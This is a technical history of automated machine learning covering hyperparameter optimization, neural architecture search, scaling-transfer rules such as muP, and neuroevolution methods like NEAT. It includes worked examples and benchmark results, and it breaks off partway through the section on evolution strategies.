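# The history of AutoML, neural architecture search and meta-learning

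## What can be automated: weights, hyperparameters, architectures and learning algorithms

Automated machine learning (AutoML) methods make choices that a machine learning practitioner would otherwise make. Machine learning programs improve at a task by fitting data, but much of the work of building one is choosing what the fitting does not determine, such as how fast the program should adjust itself, how large it should be and how its parts connect. Researchers have tried to automate these choices since the 1980s. Hyperparameter optimization tunes settings, neural architecture search (NAS) designs networks, and meta-learning uses experience on many tasks to improve how a system learns a new one. People set up every such search, so it is often hard to tell how much the search itself contributed to a good result.

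### How a network learns

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) starts with one of the simplest cases, in which the price of a house is one weight times its area, plus another weight times its age, plus a constant. Deep networks stack many such weighted sums in layers, with a simple nonlinear function between layers, and can have billions of weights.

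Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For numerical predictions the usual choice is squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(\hat{y}-y)^2$, where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $y$ the true value. A network that sorts things into classes outputs a probability for each class, and its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the right one. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. It computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves the weight the other way:

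$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial w}$$

Here $B$ is a small random batch of training examples, $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a positive number that someone picks before training.

The update rule adjusts the weights but not the learning rate $\eta$, and a model with a single weight shows how much training depends on $\eta$. Suppose the model is $\hat{y} = wx$, with one example, $x = 2$ and $y = 6$, and a starting weight of 1. The right weight is 3. At the start the loss is 8 and the gradient is −8. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first step moves the weight to 1.8 and the loss falls to 2.88. With $\eta = 0.5$, the weight jumps to 5, which is equally far from 3, and then alternates between 1 and 5 indefinitely. With $\eta = 0.6$, the first step moves the weight to 5.8, and the loss grows at every step.

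A large network can memorize its training examples, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will do well on new data. Practitioners therefore split their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to compare trained networks that differ in their settings. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate how well the chosen network will do on new data.

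### Networks and benchmarks

A convolutional network, the standard design for images through the 2010s, slides small filters across a picture, so the same few weights detect an edge or a texture wherever it appears. Residual networks (ResNets), hand-designed convolutional networks introduced in 2015, have "skip connections" that add a layer's input directly to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable.

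A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time, using the same weights at every step to update its state, a list of numbers. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, adds gates that control what the state keeps.

The transformer, introduced in 2017, processes all items in a sequence at once during training. For each item, its attention layers compute a weighted average over other items, with weightings that depend on the items' content. Most large language models are transformers.

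Researchers mostly compared searches on three datasets. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes and is small enough for one group to train many networks on it. ImageNet dates from 2009, and its standard version has 1,000 classes, with 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels stay on a server, according to *Eval Factsheets* (2025). The version of Penn Treebank that language researchers use has about a million words of newspaper text. Networks predict each next word and are scored by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the network is about as uncertain as if it had to pick among 60 equally likely words.

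### Four kinds of choice

Gradient descent already automates the choice of weights, and nobody counts that as AutoML. The practitioner still has to settle the rest.

A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the strength of a penalty on large weights. The architecture is the arrangement of layers, operations and connections. White, Safari and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural Architecture Search* that architecture search can be treated as a special case of hyperparameter optimization, but the two usually look quite different. The range of sensible batch sizes, for example, does not depend on the activation function. An architecture is a graph, and some choices about it depend on others, so the width of a fifth layer matters only if the network has one.

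The learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data into weights. A person chose the rule above, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient, but an automated search can try other rules. Practitioners call everything about training apart from the architecture the training recipe. This includes the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the altered copies of images added to the data, and the length of training.

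### Two nested loops

Automating hyperparameters, architectures or learning algorithms leads to the same piece of mathematics. Write $c$ for a configuration, meaning one complete setting of whatever is up for choice, and $C$ for the set of configurations on offer. The problem is then

$$\min_{c \in C} \; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(c), c) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(c) = \arg\min_{w} \; L_{\text{train}}(w, c).$$

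An inner loop trains one model by finding the weights with the lowest loss on the training data for a given configuration. An outer loop changes how models are built or trained, and selects the configuration whose trained weights have the lowest loss on the validation data.

Merging the two levels and minimizing the training loss over $w$ and $c$ together can remove protection against overfitting. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text classifier with a penalty on large weights, which is meant to stop it from fitting noise. If the strength of the penalty is also chosen by minimizing the training loss, the result is always the smallest value allowed, $10^{-5}$ in this case, whatever the data, and the penalty has almost no effect.

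Real training does not reach $w^*(c)$ either, because it stops after a limited number of steps. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, 2018) uses the result of those steps in place of $w^*(c)$. Once training is written as an explicit sequence of steps, $c$ can include the step size, the starting weights and even an update rule computed by a second network. The same formula therefore covers learning algorithms, and it also covers meta-learning if sums over many tasks replace the single losses. The paper's proof that the approximate problem converges to the exact one assumes that the inner problem has a single best solution for every $c$. Deep networks generally do not meet this condition, so for most of the searches in this history the formula describes the aim but does not guarantee that the search will reach it.

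For example, a practitioner who wants to sort images into ten classes might consider three learning rates and two network depths. That makes six configurations, so the inner loop runs six times.

| Depth | Learning rate | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 layers | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 layers | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 8 layers | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
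| 8 layers | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 8 layers | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The outer loop returns two layers and a learning rate of 0.01, with a validation loss of 0.55. Selecting by training loss would have picked the eight-layer network at 0.10, which has largely memorized its examples. Training failed in the last row, where the loss of 2.30 is the natural logarithm of 10, the loss of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability.

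The order of the choices matters too. Someone who fixed the learning rate at 0.001 and compared depths would pick eight layers (0.80 against 0.95), tune the learning rate for that depth, and finish at 0.62 without trying the best pair. Which architecture looks better depends on the training recipe, and much of the later argument about searched architectures concerns this dependence.

According to Franceschi and colleagues' survey, training a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 takes more than two hours on a single rented cloud machine. Six such runs are manageable, but training a thousand configurations one after another would take about twelve weeks.

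### Overfitting to the validation set

Even if a hundred configurations are equally good, their validation scores will differ because the validation set is a finite sample. The search will return the configuration that got luckiest, with a score that overstates its performance. The same happens with a test set that is used repeatedly. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, notes that popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations, which apparently voids their statistical guarantee. Cross-validation, which rotates the part of the data held out for checking, does not automatically help. In an experiment in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), an analyst used the same held-out data to pick variables and then to judge the resulting classifier, which overfitted to those data. According to the paper, cross-validation would not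 have solved the problem.

The evidence on how much damage overtuning does in practice is fairly reassuring, with exceptions. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs to see whether the configuration that finally won on validation data did worse on test data than one that had led earlier in the same run. Leaving out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved test performance at all, it did not in about 60% of the remaining runs, while in about 10% it did worse than even the configuration the run had started from. The collections differ a lot, with almost no overtuning in one and overtuning in more than half the runs in two others. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer worry most about small datasets.

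Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked the big image benchmarks more directly in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from the original image sources, using the original labelling procedures. The check was especially overdue for ImageNet, because most papers had both developed and tested their models on its public validation set. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost less. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old test images, the later ones should have lost more. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

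The largest version of NASNet, an architecture found by automated search, scored 82.5% on the old ImageNet images, compared with 78.3% for a 152-layer ResNet. On the new images it scored 72.2% and the ResNet 67.0%, so its lead was not an artefact of the old test set. More generally, model rankings seem to hold up better than accuracy figures. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as possible. Researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch and got the same ranking.

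### Search space, search strategy, evaluation

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide architecture search into three parts, and the same division works for hyperparameters and learning algorithms. The search space is the set of candidates the search can return. The search strategy decides which candidate to try next. Evaluation gives a candidate its score.

People design the search space, as with the six-row table above. Real search spaces are far larger. White and colleagues give 423,624 architectures for the benchmark NAS-Bench-101, about $10^{18}$ for the space of the method DARTS, and $10^{35}$ for NASNet's. Most popular spaces still borrow heavily from the best hand-made designs of their day. NAS-Bench-101, for example, draws on the hand-designed networks ResNet and Inception. For image classification, Elsken and colleagues conclude that a search in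 such a space is unlikely to beat existing networks by much, because the architectures it finds cannot differ from them fundamentally. A space built from more primitive parts allows more novel architectures but takes longer to search.

A well-chosen search space can also let a simple model nearly match more complex ones. Franceschi and colleagues' survey describes a 2015 experiment on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. Tuned logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in use, reached 91.56% accuracy, against 91.58% and 92.22% for two convolutional networks. It did this well partly because the researchers treated choices about text processing (which word sequences to count and how to weight them) as hyperparameters, while others had fixed them in advance.

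A search strategy has to beat random search, which draws candidates at random from the same space with the same amount of computation. In the table, three random draws from the six configurations include the best one half the time, so finding it in three trials is weak evidence that a method is better than chance. Real margins can be small. Elsken and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison in which random search reached an error of 3.9% on CIFAR-10 and 21.0% on ImageNet, against 3.75% and 20.3% for an evolutionary method. At the CIFAR-10 error rates, the sampling error of the 10,000-image test set is about 0.4 percentage points either way, which is larger than the gap between the two methods.

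Evaluating candidates takes most of the computation. Early searches that fully trained every candidate took thousands of GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day. Researchers therefore turned to proxy evaluation, which reduces the computation by training for less time, on less data, or with a smaller copy of the network. These tests usually underestimate how good a candidate is. That does no harm if they still rank the candidates correctly, but Elsken and colleagues report evidence that the ranking can change dramatically when the proxy differs too much from the full evaluation. If the practitioner in the example had stopped all six runs after a tenth of the training, a learning rate of 0.001 might have looked hopeless at either depth, whether or not it would have caught up later.

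The three parts cannot always be separated. Weight sharing is a large family of methods that evaluate many architectures with one common set of trained weights. White and colleagues point out that these methods combine strategy and evaluation in a single process. This makes it harder to tell which of the two caused the problem when a search goes wrong.

### A short chronology

- 1983: LEX, a program by Mitchell and colleagues, ran a problem solver and learned better heuristics from the results.
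- 1989: Miller and colleagues evolved network architectures with a genetic algorithm and trained the weights by gradient descent.
- 1990s: Schmidhuber, Thrun and others began work on learning to learn.
- 2002: Stanley and Miikkulainen published NEAT, which evolves the weights and the structure of a network together.
- 2012: Bergstra and Bengio made the case for random search over grids and hand-tuning. Snoek and colleagues beat an expert's settings on CIFAR-10 with Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of past trials to pick the next.
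- 2013–2015: Auto-WEKA and Auto-sklearn automated the joint choice of a learning method and its hyperparameters.
- 2017: Zoph and Le searched for architectures with reinforcement learning, on 800 GPUs for three to four weeks, and made the subject fashionable.
- 2018–2019: Weight sharing cut the cost of a search to a few GPU-days, and researchers began to test searches seriously against random baselines.
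- 2020: AutoML-Zero evolved whole learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 picked up new tasks from examples in its input, with no change to its weights.
- 2022: White and colleagues' survey, citing a count by Deng and Lindauer, put the number of new papers on architecture search over two years at more than 1,000.
- 2026: Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared nine tuning methods on autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's set-up in which language-model agents run experiments on training a small language model. Within a fixed search space, classical methods beat the agents. An agent free to edit the training code came closer, but still fell short of the best classical methods.

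## Hyperparameter optimization from grid search to population-based training

### Grid search and random search

Grid search picks a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. The number of training runs grows quickly with the number of hyperparameters, and five values for each of six hyperparameters require 15,625 runs. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed why random search over the same ranges usually does better.

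Suppose a practitioner has nine runs to tune two hyperparameters, and only the learning rate has much effect. A three-by-three grid tests just three learning rates, each with three values of the other hyperparameter. Random search tests nine learning rates in the same number of runs, and the practitioner does not need to know beforehand which hyperparameter matters.

The hyperparameters that matter differ from one dataset to the next. Bergstra and Bengio trained small networks with seven hyperparameters on eight image datasets, and only one to four of the seven mattered on any given dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but the others varied. Eight random trials matched or beat an earlier study's grid searches, which had averaged 100 trials. Random search did less well against human experts who carefully combined manual and grid search. On deep belief networks, an older design with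 32 hyperparameters, it tied with them on four of seven datasets, won on one and lost on two.

If a fraction $p$ of the search space is good enough, the chance that at least one of $T$ random draws lands in it is

$$1-(1-p)^T.$$

Sixty independent random draws have a $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%, chance of landing at least once in the best 5% of the search space, however many hyperparameters there are. But the best 5% of a badly chosen space may still be poor. If the good region fills only 1% of the space, a 95% chance of hitting it takes 299 draws.

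Progress also slows near the optimum. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) found that the best scores from random search match the pattern expected from a quadratic bowl with noise. Ignoring the noise, halving the remaining gap to the optimum takes about $2^{d/2}$ times as many draws, where $d$ is the number of hyperparameters that matter. If four matter, each halving quadruples the total number of draws.

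### Bayesian optimization

Random search makes no use of the runs it has already paid for. Bayesian optimization fits a surrogate to them, a cheap statistical model that gives a predicted loss and an uncertainty for every untried configuration. A scoring rule combines the two numbers, and the configuration with the highest score gets the next run. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, used expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a configuration would beat the best loss so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

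$$\text{EI}(x) = \sigma(x)\,\big(\gamma\,\Phi(\gamma) + \phi(\gamma)\big), \qquad \gamma = \frac{f_{\text{best}} - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted loss, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density.

Their surrogate was a Gaussian process, which treats the losses of different configurations as jointly normal, with a correlation that falls as the configurations get further apart. For example, before any runs, the model might predict an error of 25% at every learning rate, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The first run, at a learning rate of 0.01, gives an error of 20%. For another rate whose error has correlation $\rho$ with that of the first, the model now predicts a mean of $\mu = 25 - 5\rho$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma = 5\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

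| Candidate learning rate | $\rho$ | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 0.96 | 20.2 | 1.4 | 0.46 |
| 0.032 | 0.60 | 22.0 | 4.0 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0.42 |

In the middle row, $\gamma = (20-22)/4 = -0.5$, so the expected improvement is $4 \times (-0.5 \times 0.309 + 0.352) = 0.79$. The next run therefore uses a rate of 0.032, even though 0.014 has the better prediction. A rate of 0.014 is so close to the first one that it would probably give almost the same error, while a rate of 1 would be a guess with little evidence behind it.

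Snoek and colleagues tuned nine hyperparameters of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and reported a test error of 14.98%, against 18% with an expert's settings. The size of that improvement is doubtful, because Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, could not reproduce the result even after Snoek's team sent them the settings. The best search result Li's team got with the same architecture was an error of 17.0%.

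The time needed to fit a Gaussian process exactly grows with the cube of the number of trials, and the standard version does not handle settings that exist only in some configurations, such as the width of an optional layer. SMAC replaces the Gaussian process with a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and uses the variation in their predictions to measure uncertainty. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra et al., 2011) introduced the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE). TPE splits past trials into a good group (the best 15%, say) and the rest, estimates how hyperparameter values are distributed in each group, and tries values that are common in the good group and rare in the other.

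### Stopping bad runs early

These methods train every candidate to the end, although many are visibly hopeless after a few minutes. Successive halving starts many configurations on a small budget, keeps the best fraction, gives the survivors more training and repeats. Despite the name, the fraction is often a third. Here is the case of 81 configurations with a maximum of 81 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data:

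| Round | Configurations | Epochs each | Epochs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole search takes 405 epochs, compared with 6,561 for training all 81 configurations fully. In the table, every round trains from scratch. If the surviving configurations resume from saved weights instead, the total falls to 297.

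As with any proxy evaluation, successive halving may discard a configuration that starts slowly but would have finished well, and nobody knows beforehand how early is too early to judge. Hyperband therefore runs successive halving several times, varying how long configurations train before the first cut. In an example from Li and colleagues, the first run starts 81 configurations at 1 epoch each. The next three start 27 new configurations at 3 epochs, 9 at 9 epochs and 6 at 27 epochs. The last trains 5 configurations for the full 81 epochs, which is plain random search. Together, the five runs take 1,701 epochs.

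On three image datasets, Hyperband found good settings over 20 times faster than random search. On CIFAR-10 it was also more than ten times faster than the Bayesian methods, but on a dataset of photographed house numbers they were about as fast, and a version of SMAC with its own early stopping did better. Hyperband draws its candidates at random, and *DEHB* (2021) points out that in long searches it can fall behind methods that learn from earlier trials. BOHB, for example, combines the two approaches by keeping Hyperband's schedule and using a Bayesian model to choose the candidates.

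On a cluster, successive halving also wastes time because no configuration can advance until the slowest one in its round has finished. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, removed this wait with an asynchronous version, ASHA. Whenever a machine comes free, ASHA promotes a configuration that ranks in the top fraction of those that have finished its round so far. If there is none, the machine starts a new random configuration. Some promotions turn out to be mistakes once more results arrive, but only about $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ configurations in the first round, or roughly 100 for 10,000.

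ASHA tuned LSTM language models on 500 machines and found good settings in about the time it takes to train one model. Its best model reached a perplexity of 76.6, compared with a published 78.4 for the largest network in the search space. ASHA reached a perplexity below 80 about three times faster than Vizier, Google's internal tuning service, though Vizier ran without its early-stopping rule because the rule had a bug.

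### Population-based training

Practitioners had long known that the best learning rate changes during training, but a search that returns one rate for the whole run does not account for this. Searching over schedules directly is hard because the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of points at which the rate can change.

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for finding a hyperparameter schedule in a single round of training. A few dozen networks train side by side, each with its own hyperparameters. At intervals, the method compares each network's score with the others'. In one version, if a network is in the bottom 20%, the method replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a randomly chosen network in the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 at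 random, and the network continues training.

Because the copy inherits weights as well as settings, training doesn't restart from scratch. The best network at the end comes from a series of earlier networks, each trained for a while with slightly different values, and the sequence of values forms a schedule. For example, the learning rate might go from 0.10 to 0.08 to 0.064 over three intervals. Jaderberg and colleagues also tested whether the changes mattered or only the final values did. On a set of 3D game levels, training with the final values from the start did worse than letting the values adapt during training.

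Population-based training outperformed random search using the same number of networks. Average scores, with human performance as 100%, rose from 93% to 106% on the 3D levels, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on small StarCraft II tasks. For English–German translation, the baseline was a heavily hand-tuned transformer, and the gain was small. BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 22.30 to 22.65. The learning-rate schedule the method found looked much like the hand-made one.

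The method's weakness is that it selects networks by their current performance. Lowering the learning rate usually gives a quick improvement, but good manual schedules keep it high for much of training. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes how this greedy selection can produce worse results than a good manual schedule. The problem is greater in small populations. Jaderberg and colleagues got erratic results with ten networks or fewer and consistent gains with 20 to 40. The basic method also cannot search over architectures, because a network cannot copy weights from one with a different shape.

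### What tuning delivered

DeepMind used Bayesian optimization to tune AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team tuned the settings that governed play, such as how the program searched ahead and divided its time. The team mostly did not apply the method to network training, because they already had reliable ways to tune it. At first they varied one setting at a time and played 1,000 games per value. Testing six settings with five values each would have taken 8.3 days on 400 GPUs. Bayesian optimization needed only 50 games per trial. A win rate measured over 50 games has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, but the surrogate model accounted for that noise.

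In two rounds of development before the match, tuning AlphaGo's search settings raised its win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one and 64.4% in the other. The paper's abstract gives 66.5% for the tuned program, but the body reports that figure for the formula that divides time between moves, tested against a fixed 30 seconds per move. All these games were between versions of AlphaGo, so they do not measure the gain against human players.

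The best settings were far from the hand-tuned ones and often depended on each other, so changing one or two at a time would not always have found them. Tuning also influenced the design, because the optimizer gave less and less weight to fast simulated games for judging positions, and the team eventually dropped them. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, was also tuned with Bayesian optimization, and AlphaZero reused its settings.

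In a broader test, a 2020 competition gave programs from 65 teams 128 trials each on tuning problems they had not seen. Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) report in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* that 61 of the programs beat random search and that all of the top 20 used a surrogate model. The winning program, from Huawei, did as well with 128 trials as random search would have done with 15,512.

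That is a factor of 121, but the factor is so large partly because random search improves so slowly by then. On the competition's scale, 0 is the average result of a single random guess and 100 is the best known result. Random search scored 75.8 with its 128 trials and Huawei 93.5. Off-the-shelf packages gained much less:

| Method, 128 trials | Score | Random trials needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
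| Huawei (winner) | 93.5 | 15,512 |
| NVIDIA (second) | 92.9 | 12,089 |
| TuRBO, default settings | 88.9 | 2,756 |
| Hyperopt (TPE), default settings | 82.4 | 477 |
| pycma (CMA-ES, an evolutionary method), default settings | 78.7 | 220 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 |

NVIDIA's entry combined existing algorithms. It took half its suggestions from TuRBO, which runs Bayesian optimization in a limited region around good points, and half from another free package. The tasks were modest, involving tuning standard models on ordinary processors, and the rules did not allow early stopping, so the results do not show how these methods would have compared with Hyperband.

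Few researchers were using such methods. Turner and colleagues cite a survey of papers at two leading conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020. Over 80% of the papers had tuned their hyperparameters, but only 6 or 7% had used a method other than manual tuning, grid search or random search.

### When one training run is all there is

A developer who has the budget to train a very large model only once cannot run 128 trials, and even a few early-stopped runs at full size may cost too much. Tuning a small model instead and copying its settings to the large one fails when the networks are set up in the usual way. In an experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), widening a simple network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer moved the best learning rate by about a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrow network gave very bad results in the wide one.

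A tiny example from the paper explains why. Take a network with $n$ hidden units that multiplies its input $x$ by weights $U$ and then by weights $V$, so that its output is $V^\top U x$. The entries of $U$ are random numbers of size about 1, and those of $V$ are small enough to keep the output moderate. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 adds $\theta U$ to $V$, where $\theta$ is a number of ordinary size. The output now contains the term

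$$\theta\, U^\top U\, x \approx \theta\, n\, x.$$

The random starting weights largely cancel out in the sum, but the update pushes every unit in the same direction, so its effect grows with the width. Dividing the learning rate of $V$ by $n$ prevents this growth, but if every learning rate were divided by $n$, other parts of a real network, such as the table that turns words into numbers, would barely learn.

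The maximal update parametrization, or muP, sets learning rates and initial weights by a different rule for each type of layer. With Adam, a common optimizer, the learning rates of hidden and output layers fall in inverse proportion to width, while that of the input layer stays fixed. The output layer also starts with smaller weights. The best base learning rate then stays nearly constant as the network widens, so a developer can tune it on a narrow model and reuse it on a wider one. *Tensor Programs V* calls this muTransfer.

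In a translation test, tuning with 64 trials on a quarter-width model led to a median BLEU of 35.33, while five trials on the full model, which used the same amount of computation, led to 35.00. Copying the small model's settings to the full model without muP made training diverge. The main experiment tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% as much computation as pretraining, and the validation loss was 1.98, against 2.03 for a baseline retrained with the original settings. However, the baseline used a different form of attention by mistake, and the muP model kept diverging and had to be trained at higher numerical precision. The experiment therefore shows that the transferred settings worked at that size, but not how much of the improvement came from them.

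muTransfer has limits as well. Settings that control overfitting, such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training), do not carry over, because the right amount depends on the quantity of data. The theory covers changes in width. Transfer across depth, batch size and training length rests on experiments.

The other approach is to find the best settings at several small sizes and extrapolate, as developers already do for the loss itself. *Predictable Scale* (2025) proposes one such rule, Step Law. With $N$ for the number of parameters and $D$ for the number of training tokens (word fragments), the best peak learning rate and batch size are

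$$\eta^* = 1.79\, N^{-0.713} D^{0.307}, \qquad B^* = 0.58\, D^{0.571}.$$

For a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, Step Law gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. For a model ten times larger trained on the same data, it gives the same batch size and a learning rate of about 0.0003. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) re-estimates the coefficients for models below 59 million parameters and notes that the learning-rate formula covers only the peak of a fixed schedule.

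Companies publish only part of how they set up their largest runs, but the methods they have published all search at small scale and then transfer or extrapolate the results. In 2024 DeepSeek fitted its own scaling laws for learning rate and batch size, one of several such efforts listed in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026). Meta said in April 2025 that it had set the per-layer learning rates of its Llama 4 models with an in-house technique, MetaP, whose settings carried over across width, depth, batch size and training length. Much of the research in 2026 concerns mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, raising the question of how to scale each part. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) addresses transfer in such models, and *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proposes a successor to muP for them.

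## Evolving neural networks: from NEAT to evolution strategies

Population-based training mutates only the hyperparameters and leaves the training of the weights to gradient descent. Neuroevolution uses mutation and selection to find the weights or the architecture of a network. Some methods evolve only the weights of a network that a person has designed. Others evolve only the structure and train each candidate by gradient descent, as regularized evolution does in architecture search. NEAT evolves both. (Genetic programming applies the same idea to programs.)

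Neuroevolution needs only a score for each network, not labelled examples or gradients. Researchers have therefore mostly used it for reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment and learns from rewards.

### NEAT

Most earlier systems that evolved network structure began with a population of random networks. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, began with the smallest possible networks, with inputs connected directly to outputs, and let structure grow from there. The search therefore starts with few weights to tune and gains more only when they help.

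NEAT stores a network as a list of genes, one per connection. Each gene records which two nodes the connection joins, its weight, and whether it is switched on. Most mutations just change weights. Occasionally, a mutation links two unconnected nodes or adds a new node in the middle of an existing connection. To add a node, NEAT switches off the old connection and creates two new ones. The connection into the new node gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it gets the old weight, so the network behaves almost as before.

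NEAT also combines pairs of parents, which is hard because the same network can be written in several ways. Suppose two parents have the same hidden units, but one lists them as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A. A child that takes its first unit from the second parent and the rest from the first ends up with C, B, C and has lost A. With $n$ hidden units there are $n!$ possible orders. NEAT gives each new connection gene the next number from a global counter. Genes with the same number come from the same mutation, so NEAT can line them up without analysing the networks. The child takes each matching gene from either parent at random, and takes the unmatched genes from the fitter parent.

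A new node or connection usually lowers the score at first, because its weights need a few generations of tuning. To keep such networks from dying out immediately, NEAT divides the population into species of similar networks. The distance between two networks is

$$\delta = \frac{c_1 E}{N} + \frac{c_2 D}{N} + c_3 \overline{W}.$$

$D$ counts unmatched genes within the range of the other network's numbers, $E$ counts those beyond it, and $\overline{W}$ is the average weight difference between matching genes. $N$ is the number of genes in the larger network, or 1 if both are small. In most experiments, $c_1$ and $c_2$ were 1, $c_3$ was 0.4, and the distance limit for belonging to the same species was 3. Two small networks with three unmatched genes and an average weight difference of 0.5 are $3 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 3.2$ apart, which is too far to share a species. NEAT divides each network's score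 by the size of its species, so no species can easily take over the population.

The main test was to balance two poles of different lengths on a moving cart. In the easier version, the network receives the speeds of the cart and poles. In the harder version, the network has to compute them from successive positions, which requires recurrent connections. The table gives the average number of networks each method evaluated before it found a solution.

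| Method | What evolves | Speeds given | Speeds withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary programming | Weights | 307,200 | – |
| Conventional neuroevolution | Weights | 80,000 | – |
| SANE | Weights | 12,600 | – |
| ESP | Weights | 3,800 | 169,466 |
| Cellular Encoding | Weights and structure | – | 840,000 |
| NEAT | Weights and structure | 3,600 | 33,184 |

ESP evolves a separate population for each hidden unit of a network with a fixed structure. On the easier task, the difference between NEAT and ESP was not statistically significant. On the harder task, NEAT was five times faster, but mainly because ESP got stuck and had to restart about four times per solution. Without the restarts, the two worked at similar speeds. Evolving a network's structure did not guarantee efficiency either, since Cellular Encoding also evolved structure and was the slowest of the three.

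Stanley and Miikkulainen also removed parts of NEAT one at a time and repeated the easier task:

| Version | Evaluations when successful | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| No combining of parents | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random starting structures | 23,033 | 5% |
| No species, random starting structures | 25,600 | 25% |
| No growth, ten hidden units from the start | 30,239 | 80% |

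Starting from small networks clearly mattered. The effect of species is harder to isolate because the version without them also had to start from random structures, since no new structure would have survived otherwise. It failed more often than the other random-start version but took only slightly longer when it succeeded. ESP solved the task quickly with a fixed network of ten hidden units, so the 80% failure rate does not show that fixed networks are unsuitable for it.

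NEAT uses one gene per connection, which becomes unwieldy for large networks. An indirect encoding instead stores rules for building a network. In HyperNEAT, published in 2009, NEAT evolves a small network that takes the positions of two nodes as input and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of nodes sets the weights of a much larger network, and these weights tend to form symmetric or repeating patterns. Such patterns suit problems with a regular layout, such as a game board or a robot with several similar legs. Stanley and Miikkulainen had avoided indirect encodings in NEAT because they can bias a search in unpredictable ways.

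### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s and 1970s, adjust a list of numbers. When the numbers are the weights of a neural network, its structure stays fixed. The version in Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, makes $n$ copies of the current weights $\theta$, adds random noise to each copy, scores it, and moves the weights along the score-weighted average of the noise:

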